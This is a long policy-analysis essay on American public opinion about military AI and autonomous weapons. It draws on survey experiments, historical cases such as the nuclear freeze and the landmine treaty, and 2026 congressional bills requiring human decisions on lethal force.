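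Carpenter is more convincing about the Martens Clause, because people who have just read that a weapon is necessary and effective are no longer giving an unprompted moral opinion. Horowitz's result matters more for a political campaign, because a government that wants autonomous weapons will describe them as necessary, and voters will hear that before they decide. His point about people who dislike all weapons also applies to the gender gap. Women support force less often than men, so a question about autonomous weapons that gives no context partly measures their view of force in general.

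Horowitz's story about protecting American troops is close to the test needed to follow up on the nuclear experiments, but neither scholar reported results by sex in this exchange.

### A choice between two drones

A survey can separate views on autonomy from views on force by making the attack certain and letting people choose only the weapon. For *Algorithmic Aversion?*, Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka asked 999 Americans in June 2022 to imagine a UN-approved operation against the armed group Boko Haram in Nigeria. A commander had found a suspected training camp in a village and could strike it with a drone flown by a human pilot or with one that chose its own target. Both would keep UN troops out of danger, but either might mistake civilians for insurgents. The researchers randomly varied what they told people about that risk.

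The results are odds ratios, which compare the odds of a choice in two groups. The odds are the share who make the choice divided by the share who do not. With no risks stated, 7% chose the autonomous drone, so the odds were 0.07 / 0.93, or about 0.075. When the two drones were equally likely to hit civilians, the odds were 2.011 times as high, or about 0.151. That is a share of 0.151 / 1.151, or about 13%. The same calculation gives approximate shares for the other versions.

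| What people read about the risk to civilians | Odds ratio, compared with the row above | Share choosing the autonomous drone |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing specific | – | 7% |
| The same for both drones | 2.0 | about 13% |
| Somewhat higher with the human pilot | 10.2 | about 61% |
| Much higher with the human pilot | 1.2 (could be chance) | about 66% |

A modest advantage in accuracy raised support for AI from a small minority to a majority, while a larger advantage added little. About a third of people still wanted a human pilot even when that meant a much greater risk to civilians.

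In a separate survey, 300 people read the version without stated risks and guessed, on average, that the autonomous drone had a 55% risk of hitting the wrong target and the piloted one 37%. Much of the initial opposition therefore reflects a belief that autonomous drones are less accurate. But people who thought the risks were equal still tended to choose the piloted drone.

The researchers also tested two other common objections, one about accountability and one about human dignity. Telling some respondents that officers in the chain of command would answer for unlawful deaths made no clear difference. In another survey of 1,037 people, 57% thought it would be harder to hold anyone legally accountable for deaths caused by an autonomous drone, but this belief did not predict which drone they preferred. To test the objection that a machine's decision to kill violates human dignity, the researchers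 questioned 836 of the original participants a month after the experiment, including about a machine that carries out executions. Those most concerned about dignity were less likely to choose the autonomous drone, but many chose it when it was less likely to kill civilians.

The risk of error mattered most in the experiment, but opponents of autonomous weapons more often give moral reasons when asked. In the last Ipsos survey, 66% of opponents said that letting machines kill crosses a moral line, 53% that the weapons would be unaccountable and 42% that they might malfunction. People may give the reason that sounds most serious, or they may have a moral objection but set it aside when innocent lives are at stake.

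Rosendorf and colleagues used sex, age and political views only as control variables, so their analysis does not show whether the information affected some groups more than others. The experiment was also too small to show this. About 100 men and 100 women read each version, so any estimate of how much the information's effect differed by sex would have a margin of error of about 20 points. Women objected more than men to uncertain gains from AI in the workplace, so proof of accuracy might persuade them more. Young adults might also be easier to persuade, since YouGov found that 22% of those under 30 trust AI to make ethical decisions, compared with 11% of all Americans. These experiments did not directly test either prediction.

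People may also have found the autonomous drone unusually acceptable because its target was Boko Haram, and terrorists get little sympathy. *Mind over Metal*, by Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues, tested this in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. Whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference, according to Peace Research Center Prague, where several of the researchers work. Information about the risk of error affected opinion similarly in all four countries.

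Information about the people under attack might reduce support. In *Dehumanization and Public Support for Emerging Technologies on the Battlefield*, Lushenko (2025) notes that in two earlier experiments, Americans supported drone strikes most when they learned nothing about the target's appearance, sex or location. He and his co-authors have since surveyed Americans and Israelis, varying how they portrayed the target and whether a person or a machine made the decision. That experiment comes closer to what Carpenter asked for, but Lushenko had not reported its results.

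### Objections in principle and objections to results

Whether better technology would win over opponents depends on why they object. In *Morally opposed?*, Horowitz and Maxey (2026) classify opinions by whether a person holds them as moral convictions and whether they concern what the weapon is or what it does. Together these distinctions produce four kinds of reasoning, which they named in a 2020 draft. The examples in this table are invented.

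| | Concerned with results | Concerned with the weapon itself |
|---|---|---|
| Moral conviction | Moral outcome: "It will kill civilians" | Moral instinct: "A machine must never decide to kill" |
| No moral conviction | Operational outcome: "It will lose battles" | Technology skeptic: "I don't trust computers" |

People who object to a weapon out of moral instinct will probably keep objecting even if it becomes very accurate. People worried about civilians may have equally strong moral convictions and still change sides, because their conviction is about protecting civilians. Horowitz and Maxey tested this distinction in two waves of the Cooperative Congressional Election Study, the large survey that Hansen and colleagues used to study women in both parties. They found that moral conviction was common, that opponents had different reasons, and that some attitudes depended on results, especially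 the protection of civilians. The survey records sex, age and party, so its data could show whether women or Democrats are more often opposed in principle, but Horowitz and Maxey's abstracts do not include that comparison.

Other research suggests that some people would oppose military AI even if it produced good results. *Too Brutal for War* (Herzog and a co-author, 2026) randomly varied the civilian deaths, effectiveness and type of weapon in descriptions of military strikes. Deaths mattered most, but Americans also strongly preferred some types of weapon to others, even when the other features changed. In research quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The moralization of artificial intelligence* (2026), most American opponents of AI said their view would not change even if AI proved safe and beneficial, though the questions covered uses such as art and legal advice, not weapons. People may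 also be less firm than they think, since the shift from 13% to about 61% in the drone experiment is much larger than one would expect if most opponents were immovable.

### Hearing both sides

Horowitz's respondents did not hear both sides, as voters in a real debate usually do. For *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation briefed 1,202 adults on a treaty to ban autonomous weapons. The treaty would let AI find targets but require a person to decide whether to fire, and a UN agency would inspect members' weapons. Before giving a final answer, respondents rated two arguments for the treaty and two against it. The arguments against it included claims that autonomous weapons would save soldiers' lives and reduce civilian casualties, and that enemies would gain an advantage by cheating.

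Majorities found all four arguments convincing, but more people found the two for the treaty convincing (81% and 74%) than the two against it (60% and 64%). In the end, 74% favored the treaty, including 77% of Democrats, 75% of Republicans and 63% of independents. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to find the argument about soldiers and cheating convincing (65% to 58%), yet they were almost as likely to favor the ban.

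This can be consistent with Gallup's finding that a majority supports American weapons when a rival has them, because a treaty also restricts the rival. Someone can want the United States to match other countries' weapons and still prefer that nobody has them. That fits the finding in *AI on the Battlefield?* that competition does not weaken support for cooperation.

This survey did not show the usual gender gap. Among men, 78% supported the treaty, compared with 71% of women. The margin of error on that gap is about 5 points, so men's lead is probably real. It may have little to do with weapons, because men were also more favorable to testing AI programs before release (83% to 76%) and to labeling fake videos (82% to 77%). The survey also required everyone to choose a side, while other polls let people say they are undecided, which more women than men do. Support varied little by age, except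 that it was lower, at 62%, among people aged 55 to 64. The survey asked for opinions on the treaty only after people had read the briefing, so it cannot show which groups changed their minds.

### Did party leaders move opinion in 2026?

If supporters follow party cues, Republicans and Democrats should have moved apart after President Trump and Defense Secretary Hegseth publicly attacked Anthropic, especially on the points in dispute. The polls partly fit this. Support for letting AI companies restrict military use was much lower among Republicans in early March than before the deadline, and only slightly higher among Democrats, although the two polls worded the question differently.

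The parties remained united in wanting a human to make the final decision, a rule that neither side of the dispute publicly opposed. The Pentagon said it had no interest in autonomous weapons, so Republicans had no cue to abandon the rule.

Other results are harder to explain by cues from the dispute. In ITIF's survey, taken before most people had heard much about the dispute, the parties were already far apart over deploying AI weapons and forcing companies to comply. Republicans' greater trust in the Trump administration and in military force could have produced both gaps without any cue about AI. The gap over forcing companies was still almost the same in early March, even though the president had taken a side by then.

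Republicans who followed the dispute did not all hear the same message. A bipartisan group of former defense and intelligence officials sent the letter asking Congress to investigate the Pentagon, according to Rocco. Earlier research found criticism from a president's own side unusually persuasive, but none of these polls measured whether the letter reached Republican voters.

Existing data could also test the theory's prediction that the best-informed Republicans and Democrats are the furthest apart. Morning Consult asked people how much they knew about the dispute and which party they supported. If the party gap over company limits was wide among people who had heard a lot and narrow among those who had heard nothing, that would support the theory. It would not prove it, because well-informed people also tend to have firmer opinions of their own.

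### Would the gap survive a Democratic president?

Polls taken during Joe Biden's presidency found Democrats somewhat more likely than Republicans to support limits on military AI. In the Chicago Council's *Americans Broadly Favorable to Participating in International Agreements*, 78% of Democrats and 67% of Republicans wanted the United States to join a treaty limiting AI and its military uses. In a February 2024 survey of registered voters, the Program for Public Consultation's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) found 85% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans in favor of a treaty on autonomous weapons.

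The 8-point gap of 2024 fell to 2 points in 2025, after Trump returned to office. Sampling error alone could explain a change that small, and the later survey covered all adults instead of registered voters. Still, Democrats' support for a ban fell by 8 points, when it should have risen if they had been reacting mainly against a Republican president.

None of this shows how people would judge a Democratic administration that used AI to select targets. The closest precedent is drone strikes, which Republicans remained 10 to 22 points more likely to support even when a Democrat ordered them. If AI targeting followed that pattern, the 36-point gap of March 2026 would shrink by at least a third but would not reverse. Polls on missile strikes in Syria suggest the gap could instead shrink because Republicans become less supportive, since only their support depended heavily on which party held the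 White House.

Opinion on the limits companies set on military AI could change more. Republicans who opposed Anthropic in 2026 were defending their own president's authority, and they might welcome a company that refused orders from a Democratic president. Nobody can observe that before January 2029, but an experiment could approximate it now.

### Telling a cue from a conviction

A researcher could describe the same rule, such as requiring a human to make the final decision, to three randomly chosen groups. One group would see no politician's name, one would read that Trump supports the rule, and one would read that a leading Democrat does. If Republican support changes with the name, party cues are influencing opinion. With about 200 Republicans and 200 Democrats in each group, which would take roughly 1,800 adults in all, the experiment could detect a shift of 15 or 20 points within either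 party.

A leader's name is only one of the things that could change opinion. People who judge a weapon by its results should respond to evidence about its accuracy, while people who object in principle should respond to neither the evidence nor the leader's name.

| Main source of a person's opinion | The party's leader changes sides | The weapon proves safer than a human | A rival builds it first |
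|---|---|---|---|
| Party cue | Changes | Little change | Changes only if leaders use the argument |
| Judgment of results | Little change | Changes | Changes if the weapon then seems necessary |
| Objection in principle | Little change | Little change | Little change |

Interviewing the same people over several years would show whether opinions that shift during a survey experiment stay changed. Researchers would also need to ask about the subjects on which the parties now agree. Both parties want a human to make the final decision, but no party leader has campaigned against that rule, so Republican support for it could be firm or could weaken if a leader opposed it.

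## Have divided publics changed policy on war and weapons before?

Women's votes seem to have made democracies slower to start military disputes, although the best evidence comes from a small group of countries. Public opinion seems to have had less influence on weapons policy. About seven in ten Americans supported a nuclear weapons freeze in the early 1980s but did not get one. The 1997 treaty against landmines was won by a network of committed organizations with no mass movement behind it.

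A gap in opinion can influence a government in several ways. Voters may choose the less warlike candidate, or elect women who vote differently from men. A leader may give up a planned war for fear of losing the next election. Organized campaigners may turn scattered disapproval into pressure on particular officials.

Adding women to an all-male electorate in equal numbers shifts its support for force by only half the gender gap. In Eichenberg's polls from 1990 to 2003, 58% of men and 48% of women supported the use of force. At those levels, adding women would lower support from 58% to 53%. A 5-point shift matters a great deal when opinion is close, but hardly at all when 80% of men want a war.

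### Women's suffrage and war

Political scientists have long observed that democracies seldom fight one another, a pattern they call the democratic peace. In *The Suffragist Peace* (2020), Joslyn Barnhart, Robert Trager, Elizabeth Saunders and Allan Dafoe argue that women's votes are essential to it. They began by pooling the results of many experiments in which people read about an international crisis. Women generally preferred the more peaceful option and were less willing than men to make threats or start a conflict. Men and women in these experiments judged the same crisis, so differences in the news or the president can't have produced the gap.

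Barnhart and Trager expanded the argument in a 2023 book of the same name. Karim (2024), in the review *Suffragist Peace*, quotes their conclusion that the difference holds across countries and periods except when humanitarian needs or immediate self-defense come first. Brooks and Valentino found much the same in an experiment on the purposes of war.

To test whether these preferences affect what countries do, Barnhart and her colleagues compared the dates of women's suffrage with records of military disputes from 1816 to 2010. They rated each country's democracy with the Polity score, a standard scale that runs up to 10. According to the book, two democracies without women's suffrage were 3.2 times as likely to enter a military dispute with each other as two democracies with it.

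That is a large effect for a 5-point shift in opinion. It looks more plausible if both governments have to be willing before a quarrel turns into a dispute. If suffrage restrains each side equally and independently, each needs to be only about 1.8 times as willing without it, since 1.8 × 1.8 is about 3.2. Leaders may also respond sharply when support drops below half. If neither explanation holds, women's suffrage is probably a proxy for other changes in the same countries.

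The *Online Appendix for The Suffragist Peace* reports that before 1893, when New Zealand became the first country to let women vote in national elections, democracies were about 2.7 times as likely as autocracies to start disputes. This is some of the strongest evidence in the study, because it suggests that giving more men the vote did not by itself make countries peaceful. But between the world wars, the difference between democracies with and without women's suffrage could be due to chance in the basic model, and is clear only in a model that compares each pair of countries with itself over time.

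Such comparisons control for anything permanent about two countries, such as a shared border or an old rivalry. The researchers also narrowed them to shorter and shorter periods, so that they would capture only the quick effects of a change in women's suffrage. The table converts the coefficients into odds ratios, assuming they are log odds, as is usual in models of this kind. A ratio of 2 means that the odds of starting a dispute were twice as high for a democracy where only men could vote as for one where women could vote too.

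| Each pair of countries compared with itself within | Odds ratio | Odds ratio after controlling for women's civil liberties |
|---|---|---|
| 50 years | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| 40 years | 2.6 | 2.5 |
| 30 years | 1.5 (could be chance) | 1.2 (could be chance) |
| 20 years | 2.3 | 1.8 (could be chance) |
| 10 years | 2.9 | 1.3 (could be chance) |

All ten ratios are above 1, but four are too uncertain to rule out no effect. Barnhart and her colleagues emphasize the 2.9 in the last row, which suggests that suffrage had an effect within a decade. Controlling for women's civil liberties reduces that ratio to 1.3. Countries that treat women better may be more peaceful whether or not women vote, in which case the 2.9 overstates the effect of suffrage. Or the vote may lead to other freedoms that give women influence over war, and the control then removes part of the effect the researchers wanted to measure.

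They also tested four rival explanations:

- The world may simply have become more peaceful as more women gained the vote. Comparing countries within the same decade largely deals with this.
- Peace may lead to women's suffrage. A country without enemies may find it easier to reform its elections.
- War may lead to it. By the appendix's dates, more than 20 countries first gave women the vote between 1918 and 1920, and France, Italy and Japan did so between 1944 and 1946. People exhausted by a world war might avoid another one whoever votes.
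- Votes for men may bring peace too. The record before 1893 counts against this.

The third of these is the hardest to dismiss, because countries rarely adopted women's suffrage at a random moment. The evidence also depends on few cases. Women could vote in about 89% of the years in which a country had the top democracy score. The remaining years come mainly from the United States before 1920, France in the 1930s, Greece, Costa Rica and Switzerland. Switzerland kept women from voting until 1971 and has been neutral in wars since 1815. The appendix also lists Serbia, Montenegro and East Timor as recent democracies without women's suffrage, though women vote in all three. This is probably a coding error, since the three countries are missing from the appendix's table of suffrage dates, and it affects few years.

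Critics have mostly accepted the direction of the finding but questioned how widely it applies. Siegel (2023), in *The peaceful case for giving women the vote*, calls the book's argument persuasive but not perfect, and notes that the president of the French Union for Women's Suffrage told members to set aside their cause when the First World War broke out. Karim objects that Barnhart and Trager treat women as one group, although leaders listen to some women more than others. She adds that the gender gap is absent in some countries, including some in the Middle East, and that violence or childcare keeps many women from using their right to vote. Both world wars also began after many women had gained the vote.

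Barnhart and Trager reply that women delayed or softened decisions even when they could not prevent a war. In 1916, Woodrow Wilson's campaign appealed to women in the western states by stressing that he had kept the country out of the war. Wilson won California by fewer than 4,000 votes out of about a million, so even a one-point difference between women and men could have decided the state. He took the country into the war five months after the election. In Britain, 56% of women and 43% of men supported Neville Chamberlain's attempts to settle with Hitler in 1938, according to Torres-Beltran's (2024) review of *The Suffragist Peace*. Barnhart and Trager suggest that Chamberlain's belief in this support may have encouraged him to compromise. Hitler occupied the rest of the Czech lands the next spring, so public support for restraint does not always make people safer.

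### How elected women vote

Michael Koch and Sarah Fulton studied 22 established democracies from 1970 to 2000 for *In the Defense of Women* (2011). They found that countries with more women in their legislatures spent less on defense and used force less often, but that defense spending and conflict both rose under women who led governments. Women may win the top job only if they seem tough, or may feel pressure to prove their toughness once in office. Countries that elect many women also tend to have strong left-wing parties, which may account for some of the difference linked to women in legislatures even after statistical controls.

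The American Senate's vote to authorize the Iraq War in October 2002 illustrates the difficulty.

| Senators voting against the Iraq War | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 4 of 10 | 17 of 40 |
| Republicans | 0 of 3 | 1 of 46 |
| Independent | – | 1 of 1 |
| All | 4 of 13 (31%) | 19 of 87 (22%) |

The 9-point gender gap in this vote is nearly the same size as the usual gap among voters, but it comes from party. Democratic women opposed the war at about the same rate as Democratic men (40% and 43%), and women made up a larger share of the Democrats than of the Republicans. Thirteen women are too few to prove much, but electing more women to Congress would have changed this vote mainly by adding Democrats.

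Stereotypes also make it harder for a woman to win support for peace. In survey experiments, Schwartz and a co-author (2021) had Americans judge leaders who proposed peace with a foreign adversary. People were less likely to think the proposal served the national interest when a woman made it, because they assumed that women favor peace anyway. The researchers compare this with the saying that only Nixon, a known anticommunist, could go to China. A hawkish man who calls for a limit on weapons may therefore persuade more people than a woman who makes the same proposal.

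### Do leaders follow opinion?

Most American presidents who face an unpopular war say that polls do not guide them. *Public Opinion and Decisions About Military Force in Democracies* (Tomz, Weeks and Yarhi-Milo, 2019) tested whether polls influence politicians by presenting a hypothetical crisis to current and former members of Israel's parliament, the Knesset.

In the story, ten armed terrorists came through a tunnel from Lebanon to take hostages. They wounded several soldiers, and some of them escaped. The government was considering an attack on their bases, and the security establishment was divided. Half the politicians read that more than 75% of voters supported the attack and that citizens were demonstrating for it, while the other half read that more than 75% opposed it and that citizens were demonstrating against it. Politicians were more willing to use force when they read that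 the public favored it, and they believed that defying the public would do serious political damage.

The study is unusual because its subjects had held power, but it was small. According to the article's *Supplementary Information*, 87 of the 288 people contacted took part, and about three-quarters of them had left parliament. About 43 people read each version, so the margin of error on a difference between the versions could be as much as 21 points, and the experiment could detect only large effects. Politicians from left-wing parties made up 40% of the sample, compared with 26% of everyone who had served. A more important limitation here is that the politicians never read about a divided public, because a leader who gives way to 75% of voters and a street protest may ignore 55%.

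Tomz and his colleagues also tested whether voters choose leaders for their views on war. They showed Israelis and Americans pairs of invented parties or candidates whose positions and personal traits varied at random. Security policy affected people's choices about as much as economic and religious policy did, and far more than a candidate's sex, race or experience. But participants could see each position on the screen. In an actual election, many voters do not know the candidates' positions on a weapon, and those who do may not care much about them.

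Opinion can also push officials toward using a weapon. *Atomic Responsiveness* (Herzog et al., 2025) describes an experiment with British parliamentarians and with American and British officials. High public support made them more willing to endorse using nuclear weapons first against a country that had none. The effect was weaker when the other side had already used a nuclear weapon. Sagan and Valentino found that most Americans would approve a nuclear strike to save soldiers, so campaigners cannot assume that a more responsive government would be more restrained.

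Leaders can respond only to what they think the public wants. *Elite Misperceptions in Foreign Policy* (Kertzer, Busby and colleagues, 2025) compared surveys of 4,852 foreign policy leaders with surveys of 13,687 ordinary Americans between 2004 and 2024. The leaders consistently thought the public was more isolationist than it was. The researchers cite an argument that the Clinton administration left Somalia after the deadly Black Hawk Down battle of 1993 because officials assumed the public would turn against the mission, although polls showed more patience than they expected. Majority support for a limit on weapons may therefore have no effect until someone shows officials that it exists.

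### The nuclear freeze

In 1980 Randall Forsberg, an American arms researcher, proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, building and deploying nuclear weapons. The proposal was simple enough to put on a ballot, and local peace groups, churches, doctors and town meetings took it up. In June 1982 about a million people rallied in New York.

Polls in 1982 put support for a nuclear weapons freeze at about 70%. Women and Democrats were somewhat more favorable than men and Republicans, but a majority of each group supported it. That autumn, voters in eight of nine states approved freeze measures. Wisconsin's had already passed in September with 76% of the vote, while California's passed with only 52% after the Reagan administration campaigned against it.

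In August 1982 the House of Representatives rejected a freeze resolution by 204 votes to 202. Democrats gained 26 seats in November, mainly because of a recession, and in May 1983 the House passed a freeze resolution by 278 to 149, with about 60 Republicans in favor. The Senate voted the freeze down that October. Even if both chambers had passed it, the resolution would only have been a request to the president, and Reagan opposed a freeze on the grounds that it would preserve a Soviet advantage.

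The 1984 election exposed the freeze campaign's main weakness, which was that many people who agreed with it cared more about something else, such as the recovering economy. The Democratic candidate, Walter Mondale, backed the freeze, and Reagan won 59% of the vote. If 70% of voters favored a freeze, at least 29% favored it and voted for Reagan anyway. That is about half of Reagan's voters. Support for a freeze also depended on the terms, and fell well below half in a 1982 poll when the question said a freeze would leave the Soviet Union somewhat stronger.

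The campaign had some effect. Congress limited the new MX missile to 50 launchers, and Reagan adopted a more conciliatory tone in early 1984, before Mikhail Gorbachev came to power. In 1987 the two leaders agreed to scrap all their ground-launched intermediate-range missiles. Torres-Beltran credits part of the change to women, more than 75% of whom were worried about nuclear war, and argues that their concern pushed politicians toward peace with the Soviet Union. Gorbachev's reforms and economic troubles are at least as good an explanation, and after winning 49 states in 1984, Reagan had little to fear from voters who disagreed with him on arms control.

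### The landmine treaty

Six organizations founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines in 1992. They included Human Rights Watch, an association of Vietnam veterans, a group that cleared mines and another that fitted artificial limbs. They wanted every country to give up anti-personnel mines, which go on killing farmers and children long after a war. The Red Cross joined the call for a ban, and the campaign eventually grew to more than a thousand organizations. It held no rally like the one in New York and did not try to win an election.

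The campaign to ban landmines concentrated on persuading officials and rebutting the military case for mines. In 1996 fifteen retired American commanders, including Norman Schwarzkopf, who led the Gulf War coalition, told President Clinton in an open letter that a ban would be militarily responsible. Voters who distrusted peace activists could trust these men. That October Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return to Ottawa within about a year to sign a treaty. He bypassed the usual UN disarmament talks, where any country can block an agreement, which let willing governments go ahead. Princess Diana's visit to a minefield in Angola brought the publicity the campaign had lacked. In December 1997, 122 governments signed the treaty.

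The public helped the landmine ban mostly by not objecting to it. Few voters anywhere felt strongly about keeping landmines, no large party defended them, and most armies that gave them up lost little. The freeze campaign asked two superpowers to stop building the weapons at the center of their defense, and had to overcome a popular president. Because the landmine campaigners had an easier goal, the comparison does not prove that a committed minority beats a broad majority.

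The campaign to ban landmines had less success with governments that considered the weapon more important, and the United States, Russia and China never joined the treaty. Bill Clinton wanted an exception for mines in Korea, and the other governments refused. American policy has since changed with the president. Barack Obama limited the use of mines to Korea in 2014, Donald Trump lifted that limit in 2020 and Joe Biden restored it in 2022. A rule that only one party supports can disappear after the next election, which is the strongest practical reason to want a coalition from both parties.

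Support across parties does not guarantee that a country will stay in a weapons treaty if the threat it faces changes. In 2025 Finland, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, which all border Russia, decided to leave the treaty banning anti-personnel mines because of the danger of a Russian attack.

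## Which coalitions for restraint on military AI can form now?

A rule that a person must approve any use of lethal force could draw support about equally from Democrats, independents and Republicans. Limits on AI that selects targets would depend mainly on support from Democrats and independents. Congress has started work on an approval rule, but it is weaker than most Americans want, and the bill that contains it has stalled over the war with Iran.

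### The arithmetic of two demands

In Quinnipiac's March poll, 72% of Democrats, 56% of independents and 27% of Republicans opposed using AI to select military targets. How much each group contributes to the opposition also depends on its size. In the poll for Americans for Responsible Innovation, the three groups made up 34%, 34% and 33% of adults. If each is a third of the public, Democrats' share of the opponents is

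72 / (72 + 56 + 27) ≈ 46%,

and Republicans' share is 17%, or about a sixth. Equal thirds would put total opposition at 52%, close to the 51% that Quinnipiac University reported, so the assumption is good enough.

In ITIF's survey, 81% of Democrats, 81% of Republicans and 79% of all adults wanted a human to make the final decision on lethal force. If Democrats, Republicans and independents each made up a third of the sample, the figure for independents would be 75%. The table also includes the Anthropic dispute, in which Change Research found that 60% of independents sided with the company.

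| Supporters among 100 adults | Democrats | Independents | Republicans | Total | Republicans' share of supporters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side with Anthropic over Hegseth | 26 | 20 | 5 | 51 | 9% |
| Oppose AI that selects targets | 24 | 19 | 9 | 52 | 17% |
| Want a human final decision | 27 | 25 | 27 | 79 | 34% |

The first row is rougher than the others, because Change Research interviewed registered voters and found 47% on Anthropic's side, not 51%.

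A campaign that asks for a human final decision instead of an end to AI target selection gains 27 supporters in every 100 adults, 18 of them Republicans. But it makes a large concession by accepting that software may pick every target as long as an officer approves each strike. American forces used AI targeting tools to strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Lawmakers pump brakes on military AI*. That averages at least one target every 86 seconds, although many officers could have been working at once.

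Women make up only a little over half of those who oppose AI target selection, since 55% of women and 48% of men oppose it. Age matters more, and the age gap could hurt the campaign at the polls because older Americans vote at much higher rates than younger ones. The next table combines Quinnipiac's results with rough assumptions about each generation's size and midterm turnout.

| Generation | Share of adults (assumed) | Turnout (assumed) | Oppose AI target selection | Support it |
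|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gen Z | 20% | 30% | 69% | 24% |
| Millennials | 27% | 45% | 60% | 27% |
| Generation X | 24% | 55% | 47% | 42% |
| Baby Boomers | 24% | 65% | 40% | 49% |
| Silent Generation | 5% | 65% | 32% | 47% |

By these figures, opponents lead 52% to 36% among all adults and about 50% to 39% among those who vote. Gen Z and Millennials make up 57% of all opponents but only 46% of the opponents who vote. Low turnout among young people therefore cuts the opponents' lead by about a third but does not reverse it.

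### How much voters know and care

Low salience is a bigger problem than turnout. In Fox News's March poll, nine other worries ranked above AI, including inflation (86% of voters, against 66% for AI), health care (81%) and gas prices (80%). The question covered AI in general, so concern about its military use alone may well be lower. A large majority also supported the nuclear freeze, but many of those supporters voted for Reagan.

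Most people polled also knew little about the subject. In ITIF's survey, 56% of adults had heard little or nothing about the Anthropic dispute, and only 12% had heard a lot. ITIF also reports that no institution was widely trusted on AI decisions. An independent scientific or ethics board came first with 22%, the military and AI companies had 14% each, and 25% of people were not sure whom to trust. Opinions based on so little information could change quickly if a trusted politician took a side.

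Republicans are the most open to persuasion in either direction. Among Republicans who had heard of the dispute, 44% called penalizing Anthropic necessary for national security, 39% called it government overreach and 16% were unsure. In Quinnipiac's poll, 17% of Republicans had no opinion on AI target selection, twice the share among Democrats. Even if that entire 17% came to oppose it, Republican opposition would reach only 44%.

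Democrats and Republicans also largely agree on surveillance. In ITIF's survey, 74% of Democrats and 71% of Republicans agreed that using AI to monitor Americans without a warrant violates the Fourth Amendment, which protects against unreasonable searches. Campaigners could demand both a ban on this surveillance and a requirement that humans make the final decision without losing Republican support. Anthropic asked for the same two limits before its dispute with the Pentagon divided Democrats and Republicans.

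### Bills and votes in Congress

Members of Congress have introduced at least half a dozen bills or amendments on military AI in 2026, most of them Democratic.

| Measure (2026) | Main sponsors | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| AI Guardrails Act, March | Slotkin (D) | Senate bill, with no separate vote |
| Secure and Accountable Military AI Act, June 2 | Gillibrand (D) | Senate bill, with no separate vote |
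| Bill on human responsibility for the use of force, June 8 | Coons and Reed (D) | Senate committee put most of it in the defense bill |
| Protection for companies that refuse high-risk uses | Liccardo (D) | Failed in a House committee, 16–25, on party lines |
| Ban on AI independently using offensive lethal force | Barrett (R) | House leaders did not allow a floor vote |
| Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act, July 17 | Barrett (R), Beyer and Jacobs (D) | Introduced in the House |

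Senator Elissa Slotkin's bill covers the launch of nuclear weapons, spying on people in the United States, and lethal autonomous weapons. The defense secretary could waive the limit on weapons in "extraordinary circumstances". Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's stricter bill would require a congressional resolution before the Pentagon could field a fully autonomous weapon, but would still allow semi-autonomous weapons and defensive systems.

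The measure that has gone furthest is part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the law in which Congress sets military policy each year. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft in June and approved it 18 to 9. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the Republican majority accepted language mostly from the bill by the Democrats Jack Reed and Chris Coons. The draft would require that operators be able to supervise a weapon, step in and shut it down. The Pentagon would have to record how systems select targets and log failures and near misses. The draft would also ban using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, a ban that one Republican and three Democrats proposed in 2023. It leaves out Gillibrand's proposed ban on using AI to choose targets for nuclear weapons.

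Slotkin took the committee's willingness as a sign that the parties agree. "Base text means there's [bipartisan] agreement," she said of the draft that members start from, in NOTUS's *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon’s Use of AI*.

But the parties agreed on something weaker than requiring a human to make the final decision. The draft requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase that has never been clearly defined and comes from Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's existing rule on autonomous weapons. A weapon that picks and attacks its own targets while an operator watches on a screen and can stop it would seem to comply. The Arms Control Association describes the draft as largely endorsing the Pentagon's embrace of lethal autonomous weapons.

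The draft would still change something, because a president can rewrite a directive but not a law. On June 5 President Trump told the Pentagon to remove "unnecessary barriers" to rapid deployment of AI and to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, report that the provision by Mark Kelly, a Democratic senator and former Navy combat pilot, would in effect override that order.

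Kelly voted against the bill that contained his own provision because of its $1.15 trillion price and the war with Iran. In the House, Rep. Sara Jacobs also voted against the defense bill, and her office explained why while listing the bill's AI measures. The House passed its version in July by 216 votes to 212, with six Democrats in favor and seven Republicans against, but Senate Democrats blocked the Senate's because of the war and the growth in spending, according to Breaking Defense's *House passes 2027 NDAA while measure remains stalled in the Senate* (2026). In mid-October the Senate still had only its committee's version (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*, 2026). Military AI is a low priority for politicians as well as voters, and the main sponsors of the AI provisions are understandably unwilling to pass a bill they otherwise oppose for a few pages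 on autonomous weapons.

Some Republican politicians support more restraint than their voters' answers to Quinnipiac would suggest. The Republican-led House committee's version would extend the limits on autonomous weapons to mission planning and target selection, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Vice President JD Vance told Air Force Academy graduates to be "jealous and selfish" about their role as decision makers in war. Tom Barrett, the Michigan Republican behind the House amendment, says AI should never make life-or-death decisions. The bill he later introduced with two Democrats is looser. *Barrett, Beyer, Jacobs Introduce Bipartisan Bill To Require Human Oversight* (2026), from Barrett's office, describes it as requiring "meaningful human oversight or a human decision-maker in the loop", and oversight can mean much less than approval.

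The House committee vote on companies' right to refuse followed party lines, as the polls would predict. Briefly's *House amendment responding to Pentagon-Anthropic conflict fails committee vote* reports that Representative Sam Liccardo's amendment would have stopped federal agencies from blacklisting companies like Anthropic.

### After the November elections

Democrats won control of Congress in the November 2026 elections, and the new members take office on January 3, 2027. If the old Congress does not finish the defense bill by then, the bill dies and the new Congress must start again. Democrats will then write the committees' drafts and decide which amendments get a vote, the stage at which Barrett's amendment failed.

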